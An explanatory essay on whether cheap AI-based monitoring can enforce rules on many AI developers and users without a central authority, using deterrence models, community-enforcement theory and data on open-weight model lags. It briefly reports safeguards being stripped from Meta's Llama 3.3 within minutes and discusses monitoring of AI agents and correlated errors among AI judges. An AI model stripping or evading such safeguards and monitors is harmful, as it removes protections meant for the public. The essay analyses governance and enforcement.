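# Can AI-Based Monitoring Enforce Rules on Many Actors Without Centralised Control?

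## The question and its background

Enforcement in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) means observing what companies, states and individuals do, detecting violations, identifying who committed them and imposing consequences. A government might manage this while only a handful of companies can build dangerous systems, but the means of building and running them have already spread well beyond that handful. The leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, although their share may grow considerably within a few years.

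Suppose that many actors can each build or run a system able to cause great harm. A rule against doing so seems to leave two bad options. Either one body watches everyone and can stop anyone, which is centralised control, or society accepts that some people will break the rule. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this predicament as the vulnerable world hypothesis. An online essay, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, defends centralised control. It argues that only the threat of mutual destruction restrains a technology that favours the attacker, and that this threat works less well as the number of actors rises, so a central authority has to control dangerous systems before anyone distributes them. The essay acknowledges that the rest of humanity would then live at the whim of the US and Chinese governments.

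AI-based monitoring has been proposed as a third option. Monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of what actors do. When people had to do the examining, their wages limited how much monitoring anyone could afford. AI systems can examine more logs, images and records than any inspectorate could hire people to check. If this makes monitoring cheap enough, several independent bodies could monitor and sanction one another (distributed enforcement) without any of them needing power over all the rest.

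*Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports figures published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on monitoring AI agents at work inside the company. Its monitoring systems checked more than a billion decisions by these agents and blocked about one in 47,000. That is more than 21,000 blocked decisions, few enough for a human team to review. But Anthropic owned the computers, the agents and the logs, and didn't need anyone else's agreement, so these results are weak evidence that monitoring would be easy between rivals.

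When rivals monitor each other, the need to protect secrets is a bigger obstacle than the labour required. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that software can remove much of this obstacle. Unlike a human inspector, who remembers what he sees in a laboratory, a program can run on one party's private data and pass on only the answer to an agreed question. Both parties can read the program beforehand. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated such an exchange with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Harack thinks the existing technology is good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

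*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, asks the US government to speed up work on verification (establishing, to a standard another party accepts, that an actor has kept a rule) and to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power. Cheaper monitoring could itself lead to that misuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI has sharply cut the money and labour a state needs to keep a population under surveillance. *Proving the Negative*, an article in War on the Rocks, points to a subtler problem with inspections between states. Better analysis catches more violations, but it also lets the inspecting side infer more about things it isn't entitled to know.

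### Training, running and releasing a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of simple processing units and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly the units affect one another. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output for an example and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this billions of times. The main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model's behaviour in a smaller stage. This stage includes much of the work on safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

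Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights are a file, which for the top open models is about a terabyte and fits on a hard drive from any electronics shop. A rule on use therefore applies to anyone with a copy and some good hardware, rather than to the few large, conspicuous sites that a rule on training covers.

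Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers, where they can examine customers' requests, refuse them or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and change it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such a release one-directional, because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. After release it cannot observe how people use the model, trace an abuse to its source or roll the model back, and users can remove the safeguards. The framework, which comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself releases open models, also describes the benefits of openness. Outside researchers can audit an open model, a hospital can keep its patients'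 data on the premises, and power over the technology is less concentrated. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open models still take substantial computing power and skill to run and adapt, so at the frontier the danger lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This will remain true only until smaller models reach the same ability.

### Why compute can be counted

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators keep returning to it. Chips are physical objects that a seller or a government can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A small number of firms also dominate several stages of chip production. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can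 notice.

Compute also comes in units. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running

Analysts often state the capacity of AI hardware in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. If a rule applied above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), this cluster would take about 290 days to cross it. Even at full speed it would take about 116 days, so an inspector who visited every three months would always arrive before it crossed the threshold. This calculation requires only an honest count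 of the chips, but it doesn't show what the computation is for or how capable the resulting model is.

### What AI can do at each step of enforcement

AI helps most with observation, the first step in the chain. This step requires evidence, such as server logs, satellite pictures or records of chip sales, and software can work through such material around the clock. But software cannot secure access to the evidence, so it cannot check the logs of a company that refuses to hand them over.

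Detection means judging that the evidence shows a violation. AI can pick out a few unusual events among millions, but it also produces some false positives, which are alarms about actors who have broken no rule. How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice that predates AI. According to War on the Rocks, seismologists in early 1963 could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections to check a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from technical experts. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

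Attributing a violation means tying it to a particular actor. Account details may be enough when the violation happens on a company's own service. There are no good methods yet for models that circulate freely, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin as work that researchers still have to do.

AI mostly cannot impose consequences for breaking rules. Software can block a request or suspend an account as soon as it raises an alarm, but only if its operator runs the service. Fines, trade sanctions and prison require an institution with authority over the offender, which existing AI laws provide in some places and for some offences. Technical writers often don't cover this step. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), for example, deals with detection and explicitly leaves the response open.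 Even perfect monitoring would not make the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six US companies signed in 2026, legally binding. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire by a writer whose team had negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US committee on foreign investment, points out that nothing in the accord legally compels any signatory to change its behaviour.

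### Three families of proposal

The proposals fall into three groups. The first relies on monitoring by many parties. AI companies watch their customers, outside assessors examine the companies, and states check each other. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes a commercial version, in which governments license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from one of them. The second group uses controls on compute. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips, compulsory reports of large training runs and physical limits on how many chips can work together. The third group is central enforcement, which gives one body authority over all the actors concerned, or something close to it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of this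 kind, which would ban training above a threshold and create a joint technical body to verify that members comply.

These families combine easily because they cover different parts of an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten divide any international agreement into rules, institutions that administer the rules and penalise violations, and technical mechanisms. Compute controls are mechanisms, whereas the other two families are largely about institutions, and a chip registry works in much the same way whether one world agency reads it or twenty suspicious governments do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues depends so heavily on monitoring that, without it, owners might have to shut off their chips. Conversely, the multiparty control that Sastry and colleagues consider is a compute control with no single controller, since a risky training run can go ahead only if several parties consent.

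Centralisation is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who sees the data, who decides that an actor has broken a rule, and who punishes. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, treats centralisation and the strength of monitoring as distinct dimensions, which allows for both a weak world agency and a strict network of mutual inspectors. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues centralises verification but would keep military secrets and users' data from the technical body. Under regulatory markets, competing private firms see the data and judge compliance, while the government controls their licences. An AI company that polices its customers does all three jobs itself, but only on its own service, and a user it bans can try a competitor. Technical controls on compute can also centralise power, which Sastry and colleagues list among their risks, and a single party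 could end up controlling a registry that many were meant to read.

### Three test cases

Case A is a known frontier developer that exceeds an agreed training limit. Everyone knows who the developer is and where its data centres are, and the open question is what the chips inside are doing. *Proving the Negative* uses a similar reference case, a US–Chinese agreement under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. In November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI also suggested that developers work towards common limits and compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

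Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied in December with figures that the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicts text better than its o3 model (a loss of 0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better), but scores 137 to o3's 149 on an index of general capability. A limit on text prediction would therefore have restricted the less capable model first. Kaplan also says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set compute ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the highest would not have restricted most of that year's Claude models. In case A, the parties must agree on what counts as a violation before any monitor can detect one.

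Case B is an unknown group that trains a large model at undeclared sites. Nobody knows whose logs to ask for, so the search has to start with evidence from outside the group. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the task could be fairly easy if only the world's 50 largest data centres mattered. They expect inspectors will have to cover much more compute than that, especially as time goes on, and including consumer hardware would harm privacy. Spreading the work over small sites makes the buildings harder to find, but the group still needs people and chips. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reason that a very scattered project would probably involve many accomplices, any of whom might talk, and that checks on who holds each chip could still work.

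In case C, an individual commits a crime with a downloaded model. The model was trained earlier, perhaps lawfully, on someone else's chips. The offender runs it without a provider, so there is no log to examine and no account to suspend. Investigators can trace the crime through a victim, a payment or a confiscated laptop, as they would any other, but only after the harm is done. Barnett considers this too late for models that could cause a catastrophe, and argues that governments would find it far easier to prevent the training than to contain the use. To detect such a crime in advance, someone would have to look into privately owned computers, nearly all of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

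## When a rule on many actors can be enforced

In all three test cases, an actor who is thinking of breaking the rule weighs what it could gain against the chance of punishment. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice of this sort. People offend when they expect to do better by offending than by using their time and money in some other way. An offender keeps the gain g and pays a penalty S with probability p, so the expected result is g − pS. The penalty therefore deters the violation when

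g ≤ p × S

Here p covers every step from observation to punishment. If inspectors notice half of all violations and courts punish half of those, p is a quarter.

Suppose that a company would gain $100 million by training a forbidden model. A $1 million fine cannot deter it at any probability of punishment p, because the company would still come out $99 million ahead if punishment were certain. A $300 million fine deters it once p reaches one third. Better monitoring can therefore deter the company only if the penalty is larger than the gain. If the authorities also confiscate the $100 million, the total penalty is $400 million and a p of one quarter is enough.

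Where penalties are already large, the weakness is usually that p is too low. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same comparison to a data-protection law, using illustrative figures. Complying costs a firm 100 million Indian rupees a year. Not complying exposes it to a fine of 2.5 billion and a loss of reputation worth another billion, so compliance pays as long as the probability that a breach occurs and is punished is above 2.9 per cent. Compliance then depends mostly on the regulator's capacity to find breaches, and an under-resourced regulator will see non-compliance even under a well-drafted law.

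In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling S. Becker showed that offenders who like taking risks respond more to certainty of detection than to severity of punishment, as judges have long believed offenders do in general. Cautious offenders respond more to severity. Nobody knows which description fits AI developers, but in either case harsher penalties can't easily make up for a very low p, because severity has a practical limit. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and a harsh enough penalty against a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

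### When one violation is too many

A penalty that deters nearly everyone may still leave somebody undeterred. Suppose that each of N actors has a probability q of committing a violation in a given year that nobody stops. If the actors behave independently, the chance of at least one such violation is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Number of actors (N) | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% | q = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
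| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |

With q at 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one unstopped violation each year is 1 per cent for ten actors and 63 per cent for 1,000. To hold the risk at 1 per cent while the number of actors grows from ten to 1,000, q has to fall a hundredfold. Monitoring can lower q by discouraging attempts and by catching them early enough to stop them. These figures assume that violations are independent. If a war or a cheap new training method gives many actors a reason to break the rule at once, violations cluster, leaving more years with none and some years with many.

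In the 63 per cent case, 99.9 per cent of the actors comply in a typical year. For taxes and many other rules, such a high average is good enough, because the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of violations. Becker had such rules in mind when he added the harm from offences to the costs of catching and punishing offenders, and looked for the smallest total. The answer usually leaves some offences unpunished, since at some point another policeman costs more than the crimes he prevents. The same reasoning gives a very different answer for a rule against releasing an engineered pathogen, for example, because the first violation may do most of the harm.

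In *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared forests, pastures and water, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes two Japanese villages that differed in how much rule-breaking they could tolerate. In Yamanaka, during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone broke the rules of the common forest, and almost everyone knew it, but inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy. The forest survived because the villagers took wood only out of desperation and the emergency passed. In Shiwa, during a severe drought, anyone who broke open an irrigation dike could harm the others so much that everyone had to comply. The guards were as tempted as the farmers, so all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the drought ended. A village can keep that up during an emergency, but a permanent rule on dangerous AI would need similar monitoring indefinitely.

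Deterring violations can also take much less monitoring than preventing them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between rival countries to hold back AI development. The probability that monitors catch a country secretly pushing ahead is 1 − e^(−mw), where m is the rate of detection and w is the time the country needs to get away with it. In the worked example, a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to make cheating no better than cooperating. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time, and the monitors take 31 months on average to detect cheating. By the same formula, cutting the success rate to 5 per cent requires nearly eight times the rate of detection, which shortens the average time to detection to about four months. Monitoring that intensive may cost so much that countries refuse to join. For case A, the model implies that a treaty could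 discourage cheating without catching most cheats, if governments calculate as the model assumes.

### False alarms

Closer monitoring also leads to more false accusations. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, ten of whom are violators. Its monitor detects 99 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would raise about ten true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Most alarms would be false despite the monitor's low error rates because violators are so rare.

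A second check can greatly reduce the number of innocent users under suspicion. If it also detects 99 per cent of violators and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent users it examines, about ten violators and ten innocent users remain, few enough for people to investigate by hand. This works only if the second check makes its errors independently of the first. If the monitor flags virology students because their questions resemble an attacker's, a similar model reading the same questions may well flag them too. If the second check repeats a tenth of the false alarms for shared reasons like this, about 110 innocent users remain under suspicion instead of ten.

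Shared errors are common among AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With a correlation of r, a panel of k judges carries about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones, so the ten were worth about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and the nine judges were worth about two. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

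Buying the second model from another company does not reliably solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models share more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found overlap even between two different types of automated judge. Grading answers differs from policing users, so the exact correlations may not carry over. Still, a second check is more likely to be independent if it uses different evidence, such as a payment record or a conversation with the user, than if another model reads the same log.

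When there are few actors, false alarms are rarer but each one does more harm. An inspector who checked ten frontier developers every day, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per check, would make three or four false accusations a year, and any of them could cause an international incident. False alarms also weaken deterrence if they lead to punishment, because complying no longer guarantees that an actor will avoid it. If the authorities punish compliant actors with probability f, the condition for deterrence becomes g ≤ (p − f) × S.

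### Enforcement without a centre

The penalty S need not come from an authority. Actors who deal with one another repeatedly can create it themselves, by withdrawing trade, chip supplies or access to shared research from anyone who cheats. Suppose that cooperation is worth b to each member in every period, and that a member gives the next period a weight of d compared with the present, where d is between 0 and 1. A member whom the others exclude for good loses b in every later period. In today's terms that loss is db + d²b + d³b and so on, which adds up to db/(1 − d). If the others notice cheating with probability p, the threat of exclusion deters a one-off gain g when

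g ≤ p × d × b / (1 − d)

This is Becker's condition with the lost future in place of the fine. If b is $20 million and d is 0.9, the lost future is worth $180 million, and the group can deter a gain of $100 million as long as p is at least 56 per cent. If d is 0.5, the lost future is worth $20 million, and no amount of monitoring can deter the same gain. A company close to bankruptcy or a leader about to lose office has a low d. A developer that expects one forbidden training run to put it permanently ahead may also not care much about exclusion, because it expects to need the others less afterwards.

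*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022) surveys what happens to such arrangements as groups grow. If every member sees everything the others do, the patience needed for cooperation does not depend on the group's size. Members of real groups see much less, and then the amount of information per member becomes critical. If a group inspects K of its N members at random each period, each member has a K/N chance of inspection. In the example where a company caught breaking the rule loses future benefits worth $180 million, inspecting ten of 1,000 companies per period deters only violations that gain less than $1.8 million. Proposals for rivals to sample each other's computing work at random rely on similar arithmetic.

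Measuring only the combined result of everyone's behaviour works less well than keeping a separate record for each member. The pollution level in a shared lake may show that somebody cheated, but one member among thousands hardly affects it. If the group responds by punishing everybody, each member has almost no reason to follow the rule. Separate records avoid this problem because the amount of information grows with the group, and AI could make these records much cheaper to compile.

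In a large group, a victim may never deal with the cheat again, so other members have to punish the cheat. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this is possible even when members know only their own experience. Each member cooperates until somebody cheats it, and from then on it cheats everyone it meets. The fear of setting off this contagion keeps members honest. But it also punishes members who never cheated, and a single mistake can end cooperation throughout the group.

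Kandori also described a sturdier arrangement, in which every member carries a public label such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. *Community enforcement using modal actions* (Jindani, 2019) explains that a violator's label shows how many periods the others should sanction it for, and anyone who fails to do so receives such a label too. The arrangement assumes a clearinghouse that recognises violations and updates the labels, which would centralise information but leave punishment to the members. Kandori left open where the clearinghouse would come from, but AI monitoring could do at least part of its job.

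Members need to share information if a few of them will cheat whatever the consequences. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that cooperation fails in large anonymous groups when the number of such members is sufficiently unpredictable, however patient the rest are. Knowing everyone's identity helps little if members seldom meet the same partner again. Members can cooperate once they show each other blacklists of those who have cheated. A group of N members can then identify cheats in roughly log N periods instead of N, and log N only doubles when the group grows from 1,000 members to 1,000,000.

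Online marketplaces already rely on records like these, and Wolitzky describes problems with them. A seller with a terrible rating can come back under a new name, so exclusion never leaves the seller worse off than a newcomer. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers retaliated against buyers who gave them bad ratings, and in 2008 the company switched to a system that rates only sellers. A user banned by an AI company may likewise open another account, and a state that depends on a rival's exports may hesitate to report what it has found. Records also need context, because if they show only that a country cut off its partner, a country rightly punishing a violator looks the same as one that broke its own promise.

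### What self-policing communities had in common

People do police each other outside mathematical models. Many theorists had expected otherwise, because the person who punishes bears the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Ostrom found long-lived systems for managing water, pastures and forests in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the Philippines in which the users did the monitoring themselves or could dismiss the guards who did it. The rules often made monitoring nearly effortless. Where farmers took water in turns, the next farmer was already waiting nearby and could see whether the one before him ran over time. Some Spanish guards kept part of the fines they collected.

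First penalties in these communities were surprisingly low, but they rose for repeat offenders, in some places as far as banishment. A small fine was often enough because the offender also lost some of his reputation and learned that others who broke the rules would probably be caught too. Most people were willing to comply as long as most others did, so monitoring reassured honest members as well as deterring dishonest ones.

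These communities had favourable conditions. Membership was stable, and farmers expected their children and grandchildren to work the same land, which means a d close to 1. Everyone knew who had a right to use the resource. Members did not differ greatly in wealth, skill or ethnicity, and governments mostly left their rules alone. Ostrom had also picked these communities because they had lasted, and she called her list of common principles speculative.

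Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, later checked the principles against 77 cases, though many cases lacked information on some principles. Of the cases with monitors, 32 succeeded and ten failed. Where the monitors were users or answered to users, 27 succeeded and one failed. The evidence for graduated sanctions was weaker, with 13 successes and seven failures among cases that had them, and four successes and 12 failures among cases that did not. These are correlations in published case studies, and a healthy community may find it easier to hold its monitors to account. Even so, they give reason to doubt that more monitoring will work regardless of whom the monitors serve.

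The frontier developers in case A resemble a village in that they are few, well known and likely to meet again. But they are very unequal, and some may hope to win outright. The hidden group in case B has never joined the community, and the people who download models in case C come and go anonymously.

Another limitation of graduated sanctions is that they suit only rules whose first violation does tolerable harm. If a single violation would be disastrous, a community can still apply them to earlier, less dangerous steps, such as filing a late report or refusing an inspection. A developer that keeps refusing inspections can then face serious penalties before it has trained anything.

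### What cheaper monitoring changes

AI lowers the cost of each check, which can raise p. Becker expected technology to have this effect and mentioned fingerprinting, wiretapping and computers. He also cited an estimate that wages and salaries made up 85 to 90 per cent of US police costs in the 1960s. If a human review costs $100, a budget of $1 million covers 10,000 users out of a million, and the chance of detecting any one violator is at most 1 per cent. At $1 per review, the same budget covers all one million users.

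But p cannot exceed the share of activity that the monitors have access to. Suppose that they detect 99 per cent of the violations in the records they receive, but the records cover only 30 per cent of what the companies do. Then p is just under 0.3, and even perfect detection would raise it only to 0.3, so the $300 million fine no longer deters a violation that gains a company $100 million.

Cheaper checks also don't increase S or make anyone willing to impose it. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky model enforcers who find punishing a burden but do it because they benefit from everyone else's cooperation, which would collapse if they let a violator off. When the enforcers have powerful means of punishment, it is best to leave punishment to them alone. If the community also stopped cooperating after every violation, the enforcers would have less cooperation to protect and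 would put less effort into punishing. When their means are weak, it is better to add community sanctions such as ostracism. Monitoring can help by showing the public whether enforcers punish violators. It won't help much if a government knows about a violation but is reluctant to punish it because it needs the violator's chips.

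## How quickly capable models reach more people

The overall risk of a violation rises with the number of actors. More actors can gain a dangerous AI capability if a company publishes the weights of a model that has it, or if training becomes cheap enough for more groups to build such a model themselves.

### The open-weight lag

Analysts measure how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones by the open-weight lag, the time between the first closed model reaching a given level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight release, he measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights were published. Several leading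 open models were roughly two to six months behind.

| Open-weight model | Lag at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026. When Moonshot published it, it matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. The lag is measured by the age of the matched model, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model.

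Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January. Its estimate the previous October was about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*, a running collection of its measurements. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months using data on how long a task AI models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

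The lag also changes over time. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a programmer who publishes as yaroslavvb found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and later fell as low as 2.2 months. It may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months for Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models.

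### Why the estimates differ

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends partly on which skills the tests cover. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. When attacking a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps in sequence, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

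Epoch AI's general index combines many tests by a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed. They describe each model by a single number, its capability C, and each test by its difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and α determines how steeply the score rises with capability. Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test.

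The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming test and worse on a test involving images. An open model that is four months behind on average may therefore be much closer, or much further behind, on the skill that a rule is meant to control. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

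Gaps in points are harder to interpret than gaps in months. In May, Epoch AI found a lag of four months, or eight points on its index. Epoch AI also reports that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. If a company releases a much better closed model tomorrow, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months stays the same because today's best open model still matches the same older closed model. This explains how CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, could judge GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models even though AISI found it only months behind.

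The measured gap between open and closed models can also change when the tests change. Mozilla announced in July 2026 that the performance gap had narrowed to 3 per cent. In September, the best open model was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. Later that autumn, the best open model was 18 points behind, scoring 47 against 65, but by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Artificial Analysis had revised its tests.

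The true lag may be longer than any of these figures. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for well-known tests. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Four months is a reasonable central estimate for general ability, but a regulator worried about one dangerous skill would have to measure that skill separately.

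### Why nobody can recall a published model

Once a model's weights are public, deleting the original does not remove the copies other people hold on their own machines. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models have "no undo button".

A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find violators and make them stop. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though their licence prohibited it. Websites that distribute models can delete them, which makes other copies harder to find. The largest of these websites, Hugging Face, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), these websites struggle to identify and remove models that violate their policies.

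Safeguards can also be removed after a model is published. In May 2026 the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The Irish Times article that carried the investigation, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), also cites a programmer involved in making such models, who put their number at more than 3,500 and their total downloads at 13 million. These figures don't show how many people used the models or how many of them meant harm.

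Google told the newspaper that this is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own thoroughly before release. A person close to Meta said the company does not publish models that pose a catastrophic risk unless it can reduce that risk sufficiently. OpenAI took another approach with its open models and left dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the safeguards reveals less. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago doubts that this makes a model safe, and warns that a model without such knowledge may fail to detect misuse.

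If users can remove the safeguards, a developer needs to know before release what the model can do without them. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four criteria and applied them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. The criteria are the reviewers' own, and a model that fails them isn't necessarily dangerous. But for most of these models, nobody had published the kind of testing that the reviewers consider necessary before a release that can't be reversed.

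Governments have not filled this gap. The US government runs a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones, an omission MacCarthy (2026) criticises in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

### How falling compute needs add actors

Even if every company stopped publishing weights, more groups could train capable models each year, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation. Ho and colleagues estimate that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. A capability that takes C₀ operations to train today would then take

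C₀ / 6^t

operations after t years. The requirement falls tenfold when 6^t = 10, which happens after about 1.3 years. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its full speed performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so the number of chips needed for a 100-day training run falls as follows.

| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
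| 1.3 | 10²⁴ | 290 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 80 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 13 |

A cluster of 2,900 chips belongs in a data centre, but 13 chips would fit in an office. How soon the number falls depends on the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the first tenfold drop would take 2.1 years instead of 1.3. The group also needs the data and the skill to use the better methods, and leading companies keep some of those methods secret. But the trend is visible in real models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model released in December 2025, took a fifth as many. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index.

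Frontier developers benefit from the same gains. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and a few took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's view that a rule starting at 10²⁶ FLOP may miss capable models. Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵. At a sixfold yearly gain, that tenfold reduction keeps a given capability above the threshold for only another 1.3 years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms.

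Using a model is becoming cheaper as well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. AISI compared the prices of the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

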